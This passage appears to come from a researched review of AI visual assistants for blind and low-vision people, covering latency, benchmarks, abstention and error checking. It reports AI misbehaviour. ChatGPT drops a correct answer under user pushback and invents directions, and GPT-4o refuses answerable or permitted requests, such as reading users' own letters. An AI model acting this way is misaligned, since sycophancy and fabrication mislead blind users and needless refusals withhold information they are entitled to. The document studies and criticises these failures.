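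The assistant also needs a rule for when to speak. The simplest is to wait for the user to ask something. *TouchScribe* (2026) contrasts ChatGPT's live video, which works this way, with WorldScribe, a research app that describes the surroundings unprompted and adapts to the camera's movement. The paper's own system responds to the user's hands and describes an object according to how the user is handling it.

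An assistant that warns people about hazards has to decide again and again whether to say anything. Liu and colleagues had open models make this decision for each frame by asking whether the user should get a warning, with A for yes and B for no. The model gives each letter a raw score, and a standard formula turns the two scores into a probability:

alert probability = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

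With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 73 percent. The developer still has to choose how high the probability must be before the app speaks. If that threshold is too low, the app talks constantly, and if it is too high, the app may stay silent when the user approaches a step.

The assistant remembers only the earlier frames and parts of the conversation that the app still passes to the model. Passing more of them lets it remember more but increases processing time.

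### Three seconds, three meters

While the assistant prepares an answer, the user keeps walking:

distance walked = walking speed × (age of the last frame + processing time + speaking time)

A person walking at 1 meter per second covers three meters while waiting for an answer that takes three seconds to arrive. If the answer mentions a step two meters ahead, the walker passed it a second ago. If the frame was already half a second old and the answer takes two seconds to hear, the distance grows to 5.5 meters.

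Liu and colleagues want most obstacle warnings to come when the obstacle is about 1.5 to 2 meters ahead, because earlier warnings may be irrelevant or confusing. A walker then has at most two seconds to react. When they gave the models 32 frames, Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 4.6 seconds to respond and InternVL3.5 took about 15.5 seconds. In *PAVE*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured 2.5 to 6.9 seconds per answer for three small open models that they had trained to help blind people. Halving the length of one model's answers saved only about a tenth of a second, so writing the answer caused very little of its delay. Short answers still help because they take less time to hear.

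These are research setups, each with its own hardware, and commercial voice assistants can be quicker. *Audo-Sight* (2026) describes an assistant that gives a rough answer first and corrects it a moment later. Eight legally blind people tried it remotely with prepared images, and in the discussion afterward participants preferred a fast answer that is corrected later to a slow one that starts out more accurate. That makes sense for the name of a shop but is riskier for a staircase, where the user may act on the first answer before the correction arrives. Nobody was walking in this test, so it did not examine that risk.

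### Eight people with ChatGPT's live video

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a commercial live assistant. Six blind people and two with low vision used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice with Video, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. Each spent about two hours with two researchers, who stepped in when necessary to keep them safe.

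In four of the nine scenarios, participants examined objects such as a souvenir cup, spice bottles and chocolate bars. In the other five, they explored a building and its surroundings, for example to find an umbrella in a room, an elevator on an unfamiliar floor or a sheltered bench outside. The researchers wanted to see how people used the assistant and did not require them to finish every task, so the study shows what goes wrong but not how often.

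ChatGPT did well when the object was still and the answer was in view. For one participant, it correctly identified which of three chocolate bars, labeled 55, 65 and 70 percent, had the most cocoa. When glare hid the label on another participant's chocolate, it asked him to angle the bar. He didn't know how, so ChatGPT told him to tilt the bar away from the light, confirmed that this had worked and read the label. With a photo app, he would have had to take a new picture after each attempt.

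The main failure was that ChatGPT stayed silent when users expected it to speak. All eight participants tried to get a running description, and none succeeded. One man said he would rotate a bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, then said nothing while he turned the bottle fully around. Another man suspected that it only responded to questions. ChatGPT told him it could describe the view as he moved the camera, but it described one view and stopped. A woman looking for an umbrella asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before it was found.

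Directions were mostly wrong or unclear. ChatGPT told one woman there was a staircase behind her when there was none. It told another woman that the elevator should be behind a wooden door and, when questioned further, said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. It also guessed about products. When asked about the calories in some juice cartons, it said a serving typically has 150 to 170, but the cartons were labeled 35 and 100.

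Guesses like these often came with a suggestion to check the label, and ChatGPT asked one blind woman whether she could read the ingredients herself. Six of the eight participants found such requests confusing or frustrating. Several told ChatGPT that they were blind, but this rarely helped for long, and one woman said it "was trained for sighted people but not blind people."

The same woman talked ChatGPT out of a correct answer with one question. It had identified the scent of two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit. When she asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and claimed that peppermint citrus was on the label. This tendency to agree with the user against the evidence is called sycophancy. ChatGPT also told people that they were almost there when it had sent them the wrong way.

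Some participants still found ChatGPT useful when they combined it with their own skills. A woman with some vision in one eye couldn't make out the glass doors she was looking for, so she asked for another landmark. ChatGPT told her to head for the bright area, and she reached the entrance by doing that while listening for people coming in. OpenAI warns against using the feature for live navigation, but the warning appeared only briefly on the screen and screen readers couldn't read it.

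### What has changed since that study

Google's Guided Vision addresses some of these complaints by describing scenes live and telling users where to aim, but it has no published error rate, so it is unclear how much more reliable it is than ChatGPT was in late 2024.

The underlying models have also become better at taking blindness into account. In one VIABench example, a user asked for help checking how much time was left on a washing machine. GPT-5, released in August 2025, explained that the display wasn't readable from that angle, told the user how to move the camera and mentioned a cable on the floor. Two smaller open models said the display was visible on the machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro understood what the user needed but gave the wrong number of minutes.

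### Tests on blind people's own videos

Researchers have begun to test models on videos recorded by blind people, which contain blur, odd angles and covered lenses. *EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,392 such videos and 5,311 questions that blind people had asked or approved. The best of 16 models answered close to 60 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 87.4 percent for people. The videos come from China, but according to a presentation by NExT++, China-specific content made little difference to the results.

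Li and colleagues rewrote EgoBlind's reference answers to include directions, distances and safe actions where the question called for them. They then trained models on the new answers and rewarded correctness first and helpfulness second. Their best result came from InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model. (The number of questions in each category follows from the published percentages.)

| Category | Questions | Before training | After training |
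|---|---|---|---|
| Reading information | 522 | 56.3% | 64.6% |
| Safety warnings | 245 | 46.5% | 75.1% |
| Navigation | 148 | 52.0% | 64.9% |
| Other resources | 81 | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| Using tools and appliances | 61 | 75.4% | 62.3% |
| Social situations | 34 | 58.8% | 73.5% |
| All | 1,091 | 54.4% | 67.0% |

Training helped most with safety questions, but a quarter of those answers were still wrong. The untrained model did worst on questions that began with "where", getting 38 percent right. After training, its lowest score was 50 percent, on both "where" and "what" questions. The drop in accuracy on tool questions after training may partly reflect the scoring. The researchers explain that untrained models sometimes earned credit by listing several possible actions, such as pressing a button and pulling a handle, when only one was right.

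Little of the score depended on having video. An earlier version of the trained model got 66.1 percent with the full video and 59.3 percent with only the last frame. Putting the frames in random order lowered its score by only 1.5 points. With no picture, it got 27 percent, presumably by guessing from the question. The questions are therefore mostly about what is in front of the camera at that moment, and a good score on them is weak evidence that a model can follow movement. All the models that Li and colleagues tested failed when an exit's direction changed after the camera had swung around, and when motion blur hid a hazard.

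*VisAssist* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in models tested on another collection of videos filmed by visually impaired people. The models had severe trouble with spatial questions when the viewpoint moved. They also could not tell whether information was missing from the scene or the camera had captured it badly, which led to hazardous hallucinations.

### Warning people before they ask

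EgoBlind tests only answers to questions, but someone about to walk into a pole won't know to ask about it. VIABench also tests whether models can give a warning unprompted. It contains 761 videos, totaling 47 hours, with 14,526 annotations. Blind and visually impaired people recorded 530 of the videos. Sighted annotators acted out the other 231 to provide examples of step-by-step guidance, so the guidance scores are less representative of how well models would guide blind people, who may move differently.

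For each event, such as a step or a crosswalk, annotators marked the period in which a warning would be useful. A warning within that period scores between 0 and 1 depending on its content, and any other warning scores 0. The average over all events is then converted to a score out of 100. For example, a model that warns in time about four of ten steps and gets half credit each time scores 20.

| Model | Unprompted warnings | Answers to questions | Step-by-step guidance |
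|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3 | 58.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.5 | 39.5 | 20.1 |
| LiveCC | 3.1 | 37.1 | 22.0 |

LiveCC, built for live commentary, spoke during 76 percent of the warning periods but scored only 3.1, because it mostly narrated the scene. The formula doesn't penalize needless warnings, so even the low scores in this column may be too high for a model that talks too much. On pedestrian traffic lights, GPT-5 scored 8.7 and Gemini 28.7.

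The test may have put the commercial models at a disadvantage, since they had to decide on warnings from single frames, which can't show that someone is drifting off a path. On the other hand, GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own. All five models are old as of December 2026, and newer ones would probably do better, at least on the questions.

Speed is a separate obstacle. Asking a model about a 53-second clip one frame at a time took 345 seconds. The researchers' method, which processes the whole clip at once, took 77 seconds and found the same events. That is still longer than the clip, so a live assistant on the same hardware would fall further and further behind.

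### The escalator that was a staircase

Blind people sometimes ask about things that aren't there, because they have to infer their surroundings from touch, sound and memory. In one VIABench video, a user standing on an ordinary staircase asks why the escalator isn't moving and whether there is a power outage.

InternVL3.5-8B accepted the mistaken premise and suggested a malfunction or maintenance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B said that the escalator might be out of service and advised asking the staff. Both answers sound reasonable, but they would leave the user waiting at a fixed staircase. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both explained that these were fixed stairs with escalators on either side, but neither made clear that the available escalator was on the right, according to the reference answer. GPT-5 suggested moving left or right until the user felt a handrail, then stepping on if the handrail was moving,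 which could lead someone onto an escalator running the wrong way.

Correcting the user is harder than answering because the model has to give the picture more weight than the question. A participant in the ChatGPT study noticed this problem when she asked whether there were any signs and the assistant seemed to assume that there must be some. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) reports similar behavior on 98 videos by blind and low-vision people, with models consistently giving definite answers to adversarial questions instead of admitting uncertainty.

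A user can lower the risk by asking "What am I standing on?" before asking why it isn't moving. But this only helps people who already doubt their assumption, so the assistant should still check it.

### Errors on a moving robot

*WanderGuide* (Kuribayashi, Uehara and colleagues, 2025) counted GPT-4o's errors as blind people walked around a building. Its suitcase-shaped robot leads the user while GPT-4o describes the surroundings and answers questions. Five blind people used it to explore two floors of a science museum, for 20 minutes per task. The researchers then checked everything the model had produced against the saved images.

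| Result | Descriptions (164) | Answers (53) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 117 | 21 |
| Misread text | 31 | 9 |
| Wrong object | 6 | 6 |
| Object or text that did not exist | 11 | 15 |
| Misunderstood the user | – | 5 |
| User asked about something absent | – | 1 |

An output with two kinds of error appears in both rows. Overall, 29 percent of the descriptions and 60 percent of the answers contained an error. Both rates were higher than in the two-week diary study of GPT-4o, probably because the robot gave longer descriptions and often tried to read distant signs. The 60 percent figure is rough because it is based on only 53 answers and five people.

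Most of the difference came from invented content, which appeared in 7 percent of the descriptions but 28 percent of the answers, often after people had asked for more detail. Many of the other errors were close to correct, such as mistaking a tall table for a reception desk.

Each description took four to six seconds to generate. At the robot's original default speed of half a meter per second, the user would move two to three meters in that time. The delay was tolerable because the robot used its own sensors to steer around obstacles, and a late description of an exhibit is merely confusing. A person with only a phone or glasses has no robot to steer them around obstacles.

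### What glasses change

Glasses put the camera near eye level and leave both hands free for a cane and a door handle. Kuribayashi and colleagues note that users have to point a handheld device at whatever interests them, which takes a lot of concentration in an unfamiliar place full of obstacles. With glasses, they turn their head instead.

Camera height can also matter. The first version of the robot had low-resolution cameras half a meter above the floor, and users complained that the descriptions lacked specifics such as the names of shops and exhibits. The researchers added a sharper, wide-angle camera higher up. Because they changed the height, resolution and lens together, height alone may not explain the improvement. Results from a robot are also only indirect evidence about glasses.

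Users still have to aim glasses. People who can't see may turn an ear toward a sound instead of their face, which points the camera away from the source. "Straight ahead" then means the way the head is facing, but the user may take it to mean the way their feet are pointing. A wide lens makes it easier to get an object into the picture but captures less detail. If it covers twice the width with the same number of pixels, a label appears at half the width and height, so it gets a quarter of the pixels. For small print, holding a phone close to the package is often better.

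### "Where did I leave it?"

ChatGPT's live video had trouble keeping track of what users had already done. It sent two participants who were looking for an umbrella back to parts of the room they had already searched, and outdoors it told people to turn around when they had already done so. Glasses that record all morning could, in principle, help someone find their keys in the afternoon, but that would require keeping track of events for much longer.

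As the WanderGuide robot moves, it stores images and descriptions with their positions on its map. If the user asks to go back to the blue sofa, the robot finds the best-matching image or description and drives to that position. This works well for a sofa because it stays in place.

*Have I Scene This Before?* (Liang, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tests a more demanding kind of memory, called spatially grounded conversational reasoning, or SpaCR. An assistant has to combine what it saw earlier with what the user said about it. For example, the user points out which things belong to a friend and later asks how many of them would fit in a box. The test has 3,100 questions about 620 video sessions of real rooms. A language model wrote the conversations.

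The best existing method, Gemini 3.7 Flash searching back through the video, answered 43.1 percent of questions correctly. The researchers' system reached 52.5 percent. It estimates the three-dimensional shape of the room, keeps a record of each object's size and position, and attaches the user's remarks to that record. Removing the spatial details from a version that scored 51.5 percent lowered its score to 34.9 percent, so a record of which objects exist is evidently much less useful without their locations.

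About 85 percent of the questions asked for a count, and none of the videos came from blind people, so the scores don't measure how often an assistant would find a set of keys. The design could also have trouble with keys because it deletes objects it has rarely detected, and keys may be in view for only a second. It recognizes an object again mainly by its position, so if someone moves the keys from the table to a coat hook, it might record them as a second set. A useful answer would include the time as well as the place, such as "on the hall table at 8:40 this morning", so that the user can judge whether anyone is likely to have moved the keys since.

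## Whether the assistant says when it cannot tell

Visual assistants often answer questions when the picture doesn't show enough information, and they sometimes refuse answerable ones. In the two-week diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, GPT-4o guessed at unreadable print but abstained on 59 questions that were answerable from the photos.

### Three reasons for not answering

An assistant may withhold an answer because the picture doesn't show enough, because the model's confidence is low, or because a rule forbids the answer. The user needs to know which reason applies, because each calls for a different next step.

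| Reason | A useful reply | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The picture lacks the evidence | "The date isn't on this side of the carton." | Turn the carton and take another photo |
| The model is unsure | "The gate is B3 or B8. The number is blurred." | Move closer, or ask someone |
| A rule forbids the answer | "This app doesn't identify people from their faces." | Ask a person, since a better photo won't help |

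"Sorry, I can't help with that" could mean any of the three. Someone who hears it may keep retaking photos of a letter that the app will never read aloud.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two figures describe how well an assistant chooses when to answer:

coverage = questions answered ÷ questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

In the diary study, GPT-4o answered 468 of 549 answerable questions, a coverage of 85 percent. Of those answers, 122 were at least partly wrong, a selective risk of 26 percent. If it had withheld half of the wrong answers and no correct ones, it would have given 407 answers, 61 of them wrong. Coverage would have dropped to 74 percent and risk to 15 percent.

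Any real system withholds some good answers along with the wrong ones. If GPT-4o had withheld one good answer for every wrong one, coverage would have fallen to 63 percent and risk to only 18 percent. If it had withheld answers at random, risk would have stayed at about 26 percent however few questions it answered.

How cautious an assistant should be depends on what a mistake would cost. It should answer only if:

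chance of error × harm of a wrong answer < harm of no answer

If a wrong shirt color is twice as bad as no answer, the assistant should answer whenever its chance of error is below 50 percent. If a wrong medicine dose is a hundred times as bad as no answer, it should answer only when that chance is below 1 percent. An app that uses the same threshold for every question will withhold too many answers about shirts or give too many wrong ones about doses.

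The diary figures also leave out 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photos. Any definite answer to those would have been a guess, so the risk across all the questions was probably higher than 26 percent.

### What a spoken "probably" is worth

To apply such a threshold, an app needs a confidence score for each answer. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that 80 of every 100 answers scored at 80 percent are correct. But calibrated scores can still be useless for telling good answers from bad ones. About 74 percent of GPT-4o's answers in the diary study contained nothing false, so a score of 74 percent on every answer would have been calibrated.

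The word "probably" in a reply may not reflect any confidence score, because the model generates it the same way as any other word. Answers with "probably" may be right 60 percent of the time or 95 percent, and the only way to find out is to check many of them against the truth. Answers without it are not necessarily more reliable.

Developers can estimate a model's confidence in other ways. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) describes a method that generates ten answers to the same question and groups those with the same meaning. If the model reads a date stamp ten times and gives six different dates, the app should abstain. Another method adds noise to the picture and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. If the probability hardly changes, the model may not have been relying on the picture much. But generating ten answers takes extra time, and a model that misreads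 a digit the same way every time will look certain.

### Why models answer anyway

Like Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, He and Chen suspect that training rewards models for answering even when the evidence is missing. Because the answers are worded fluently, users can't tell which ones are guesses.

A model often contains the information it needs to recognize that it can't answer a question. In a study by He and Chen, a simple classifier was trained on the internal values of a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, recorded just before the model began its reply. The classifier distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a score of about 91 out of 100, but the model declined to answer only 13 percent of the unanswerable ones.

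In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) found a similar signal in other models. Shifting a model's internal numbers in the direction associated with missing evidence made it abstain more, and shifting them the other way made it abstain less. They also examined made-up answers from models that write out their reasoning first. In 24 percent of those from one version of Qwen3-VL, the reasoning expressed doubt that the final answer left out, so a blind user who heard only the final answer would miss the warning.

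### Tests with hidden objects

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models decline to answer spatial questions when the evidence is missing. They placed furniture or another object between the camera and a target in computer-generated indoor scenes. Questions about the target's position, distance or size counted as unanswerable when less than 5 percent of it was visible. They instructed the models to choose "Cannot determine" if the picture didn't show enough.

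The table shows the five commercial models. The coverage and risk figures follow from the published rates.

| Model | Answerable questions: correct | Unanswerable questions: declined | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% | 67% | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.2% | 8.4% | 97% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% | 91% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% | 79% | 44% |
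| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% | 82% | 40% |

GPT-4o declined three times as many unanswerable questions as the much newer GPT-5.4. But only 42 percent of its abstentions were justified, because it also declined many questions it could have answered. It left a third of all questions unanswered, and the answers it gave were wrong about as often as GPT-5.4's. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest risk of the five models. The scenes were artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to real photos, such as one of a blurred label in someone's kitchen, but they show that a newer model isn't necessarily better at abstaining.

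The researchers also tested whether models notice when they need a better view, using pictures in which perspective made the smaller of two objects look larger, or made two identical ones look different. When GPT-5.4 had to pick the most informative of five views, it succeeded 71 percent of the time. In a second test, it had to either answer correctly from the misleading view or abstain and then pick the better one, and it succeeded only 28.5 percent of the time. An assistant with this weakness might give good advice about where to stand for the next photo, but only if the user thought to ask.

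### Tests on blind people's videos

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* tested whether models would decline to answer 294 questions about things missing from blind people's videos. When asked what was written on a parcel, for example, one model answered "Amazon" although the video didn't contain that information.

Seven small open models scored between 7.7 and 17.7 out of 100 on unanswerable questions, and six of them scored below 15. LLaVA-Video had the worst score on these questions (7.7) but the best on questions about the appearance and number of objects (78.2). The scoring may make the models look worse than they were, because the only accepted answer was that the video held too little information, even for questions such as whether a certain object was in view. A model that answered "no" to such a question could lose credit for a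 reasonable reply.

Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt in April 2026 that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". This is an impression, because the study scored whether answers were right and did not measure how confident they sounded. Hildebrandt illustrates the danger with a person who holds two nearly identical medicine boxes and takes the wrong one because the AI picked it. If the AI had declined to choose, the person would have known to ask someone.

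### Results on newer models

In September 2026, He and Chen published results for three more recent commercial models. They used ordinary photographs and 300 questions, half of them unanswerable, usually because the relevant detail was too small or hidden behind something. They first gave the models only the photo and the question. In a separate test, they asked the models to judge whether the question was answerable.

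| Model | Unanswerable questions: abstained without a prompt | Unanswerable questions: recognized when asked | Answerable questions: recognized when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

An app could therefore ask the model whether the photo is good enough before asking for the answer. Suppose a user asks 100 questions, 10 of them unanswerable. Without this check, GPT-5.4 mini would flag about one of the 10. With it, the model would flag about nine, but it would also reject nine of the 90 answerable questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 would flag all 10 but reject 55 answerable questions, which would make the app almost unusable.

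The models were somewhat better at abstaining on questions about text than on questions about counting. Without a prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on 48 percent of unanswerable questions about text and symbols, but on only 8 percent of those about the number of objects. The text result is based on 21 questions.

All three models are small and cheap, and their makers' best models may do better. AI models wrote and checked the questions. A human expert who reviewed 100 of them confirmed 93, so a few of the "unanswerable" questions may have had answers, but too few to explain abstention rates below 25 percent.

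### Can an instruction fix it?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to admit when it can't tell. To judge whether this works, researchers have to count needless abstentions too, because a model that refuses everything will catch every unanswerable question. *Dr. No* (2026), which describes a method for making models abstain, reports a score that gives credit only when a model answers a solvable question and also declines its unsolvable twin. Pramono and colleagues use a formula:

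score = accuracy × (unanswerable questions declined − answerable questions declined)

Accuracy here is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. A model with 70 percent accuracy that declines 60 percent of unanswerable questions and 5 percent of answerable ones scores 0.70 × (0.60 − 0.05), or 0.385. A model that always or never declines scores zero, and negative scores also count as zero.

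The tests used pairs of simulated videos. In one pair, for example, one video showed where a falling ball landed and the other stopped too early to show it. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 30 percent of unanswerable questions by default and 83 percent when told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Needless abstentions rose only from 1.5 to 4.2 percent, and accuracy stayed at 72 percent.

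The default abstention rate of 30 percent is inflated by questions with an obvious false premise, such as one about a ball of a color that doesn't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained only 11 percent of the time when a wall hid the outcome, and 6.5 percent when the video stopped too early.

Other tests found larger drawbacks to prompting models to decline unanswerable questions. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to check first whether the target was visible and the viewpoint reliable, it declined 30 percent of unanswerable questions instead of 8 percent, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 66 to 55 percent. On the blind people's videos, an instruction to reply "Not enough information" when necessary helped all seven models. Most still got no more than half of the unanswerable questions right, and the two that improved most began to use the phrase on questions they could have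 answered. The simulated videos may have been easier because the outcome was either clearly visible or missing, whereas a label in a real photo can be partly readable.

Training can improve both a model's ability to recognize unanswerable questions and its accuracy on answerable ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL on scenes with hidden objects and misleading perspectives. On new scenes, it declined 95 percent of unanswerable questions, up from 69 percent, and its accuracy on answerable ones rose from 53 to 75 percent. He and Chen trained a smaller version first to decide whether a question was answerable and then to explain what was missing. It declined 86 percent of the unanswerable questions and attempted 87 percent of the others. The explanation could be as useful to a blind person as the abstention, because someone who is told "the label is cut off on the right"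 has an idea of how to take the next photo.

### When a rule forbids the answer

Some abstentions happen because the developer has decided that the model shouldn't answer, and better photos or training don't prevent them. In the diary study, 91 of the 551 entries contained something sensitive, such as a medical document, financial information or a face. GPT-4o abstained on text mostly because it treated the text as sensitive, and it also abstained on 15 requests to identify people or objects.

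The refusals were inconsistent, so users couldn't predict which requests would work. GPT-4o refused to read the details on one man's mail but read another man's letter in full, including his salary information. It also read out medical labels that showed participants' full names. It refused several times when one woman asked about gender and eye color, but gave two other participants descriptions of their own appearance. Another man got past the filter by accident when he mistyped his request as "Discord a man there". These findings come from one 2024 model with almost no instructions from the app, so current assistants may refuse different requests.

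Rules about faces mainly protect the people in the picture. A stranger on a train hasn't agreed to be identified, and a stalker could use an app that names people from their faces. A guess about someone's gender can also be wrong and hurtful. These are good reasons not to name strangers, but weaker reasons to withhold a description of a beard or a coat, which any sighted passenger can see. They hardly apply to a user who asks about her own eyes.

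It is less clear whom a refusal to read a letter protects. The model can't identify the letter's owner, and someone could photograph a neighbor's bank statement. But a sighted person can read the statement without an app, so refusing mostly stops blind people. It also doesn't keep the contents from the company if the photo has already reached its server.

A blind person's alternative is often to show the letter to a relative, a neighbor or a volunteer, so a rule meant to protect privacy can force them to give it up. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues call such rules "artificial barriers" to information that blind people may struggle to get in private.

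Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues want assistants to warn users about sensitive content, then let them decide whether to have it read. But unless the model runs on the phone, the first photo has already been sent to a server by the time the warning appears.

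## Checking an answer and recovering from an error

When an assistant gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, the user has to catch the mistake. A school employee who wanted to give relatives an office number for emergencies asked Be My AI to read the extension off the phone. The employee dialed it to see whether the office phone would ring, and reached the school counselor. The app apologized when told the extension was wrong, but the employee would have to check any new number the same way.

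*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports this case from interviews with blind users. To recover from an error, a user has to notice it, work out what caused it, choose a remedy and check whether it worked. Many errors go uncorrected because the user doesn't notice them.

### How many errors people notice

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) reports an experiment in which 12 blind people tried to catch an app's mistakes at home. Each received the same 15 packaged products, including Coke and Diet Coke and two flavors of sparkling water. They picked up a product, photographed it, heard the app name it, and judged whether the name was right and how sure they were. Each person went through the full set twice, for a total of 30 trials.

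The app was correct about three-quarters of the time. On average, participants caught 49 percent of its errors, and they did no better in the second round (46 percent) than in the first (51 percent). Their confidence was a poor guide to whether a name was right, since they were certain or very certain in 84 percent of the trials in which they accepted a wrong name and 90 percent of those in which they accepted a right one.

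Participants' checks still helped somewhat. Over 30 trials, the average participant accepted about 22 correct names and 4 wrong ones, and rejected fewer than one correct name. Of the names participants accepted, 86 percent were correct, compared with 77 percent of all names.

The app was an older kind of recognizer that gave only a product name, and the researchers expect errors to be harder to find in the long descriptions newer assistants give. Participants also knew which 15 products they had and that they were supposed to look for errors. People check less in everyday life. When asked about the camera apps they already used, participants said in 9 of the 20 answers that they never verified the results.

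In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested longer descriptions with 15 blind people, some of whom could perceive light. They used nine difficult images, including a medicine bottle, a map and a chart. For three images, each participant got a single description. For another three, they got a list of nine descriptions, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the last three, software combined the nine descriptions of each image and pointed out where they differed. Participants had four minutes per image to name anything unreliable.

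| | One description | List of nine | Combined, with differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| False claims among them | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Claims the image could not settle | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The remaining flags were for opinions or were irrelevant. With single descriptions, participants found only seven false claims in 45 viewings. The study doesn't report how many errors the descriptions contained, so these counts don't give a detection rate. Nine descriptions also contain more errors than one, which explains part of the increase. But false alarms made up a smaller share of the flags in the combined version than with a single description, so participants were not simply becoming suspicious of everything.

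When participants had only one description, they mostly flagged missing details, which are a weak clue to whether the rest is true. One woman considered the description of a chart very reliable because it never used words like "perhaps", but the chart was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors.

### What people check answers against

Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 people, all but one of them totally blind, in September and October 2023. Before the interview, they asked each person for three examples of an app's answers, chosen to show high, low and uncertain confidence. Everyone used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, which had just come out, so most of the errors came from older software.

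Many errors involved document layout. Seeing AI expanded "10/01" on a work form to October 1, when the form meant January 10. It read a few lines of a brownie recipe, then some nutrition facts, then more of the recipe. It also read the questions on forms without mentioning the checkboxes or answer blanks. The software also handled some languages and cultures badly. Participants could not get usable readings of Korean text or of an Arabic and English edition of the Quran, and Seeing AI described a Cambodian dancer on a T-shirt as an animal. Newer models would probably keep the recipe together, but "10/01" would still be ambiguous.

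Participants learned what to expect from an app by trying it on things they already knew. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands that the bar didn't sell. Prior knowledge also let people easily correct small mistakes, such as a web address ending in "dot corn" or a snack called "Heetos".

Participants caught other errors by touch and hearing. One app described a package as possibly ice pops, but its owner felt three corncobs under cellophane. Another participant recognized a lavender shirt by its material after Seeing AI had called it light blue, and a third could tell canned beans from canned corn by shaking them. Users can also tell vinegar from oil by smell once the bottle is open. But they can't use any of these senses to tell a 100 mg tablet from a 200 mg one in an identical bottle.

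Prior knowledge can also make people doubt a correct answer. Be My AI told the school employee that there was a vending machine in the staff room. The employee doubted this because none of their previous schools had one, but a colleague confirmed it.

If a second app disagrees with the first, the user knows that something is wrong but not which app is right. When TapTapSee and Seeing AI described the same room, one participant was left wondering whether an object was a clock or a hat. The second app may also be unable to check the first one's answer. Be My AI listed the buttons on a grill in an order that the grill's owner knew was wrong, but Seeing AI couldn't determine the correct order because the buttons had symbols instead of text.

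Each way of checking has its own costs.

| Check | Time | Privacy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, sound or smell | Seconds | Nobody else is involved | Full |
| Memory of the place or product | Seconds | Nobody else is involved | Full, but little use in a new place |
| Second app | Another photo and another answer to listen to | A second company may receive the photo | Full |
| Sighted person nearby | A moment, or hours if nobody is home | Someone the user knows sees the letter or the room | Depends on that person's being there |
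| Remote volunteer or agent | Connecting, then explaining the problem | A stranger sees whatever the camera shows | Available without relatives, but still relies on a person |

The easiest checks work for only some questions, so people save the ones that take more effort for when a mistake would matter. One interviewee, on the way to university, asked the driver about the color of a shirt, since the driver was there anyway. In the ten-day study of Be My AI, participants wanted a sighted person or several AI tools to confirm medication labels, test dates and medical reports.

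Another interviewee needed a parent's help only once, to learn where on the utility bill to point the camera so that it would capture the amount due but not the account number. The amount is always in the same place, so the interviewee could read later bills alone.

### Finding the cause

A user who knows that an answer is wrong may still not know why. One person told Alharbi and colleagues that poorly taken photos might sometimes cause what seemed like the app's mistakes. If the photo cut off a label, the user needs a new photo. If the model misread clear text, a more specific question may be enough, and if it misunderstood the question, the user needs to rephrase it. The wrong answer can sound the same in all three cases. Garg and colleagues point out that most apps offer little to help users identify the cause, such as a confidence rating or alternative descriptions.

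Users can respond more easily when an app reports that it has failed. The recognizer in the 12-person experiment was set to answer "Don't know" when its confidence was low, which happened 216 times. Participants usually turned the product to show another side, and sometimes moved the camera or put the product somewhere else. They tried again without changing anything in only 10 cases. When the recognizer gave a wrong name, participants had no such prompt to try another angle.

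The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether confidence ratings would help. An app had told one of them that their cat was a rattlesnake, and they thought "10% rattlesnake" would at least have conveyed some doubt. Another would take a low rating as a sign to find a person to read the text. A third objected that the app can't measure its own accuracy because it has no original document to compare its reading with. This objection is partly right, because even a calibrated rating can't show whether a particular reading is correct. It also can't show which line is wrong, which one participant wanted to know.

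### How 363 conversations went

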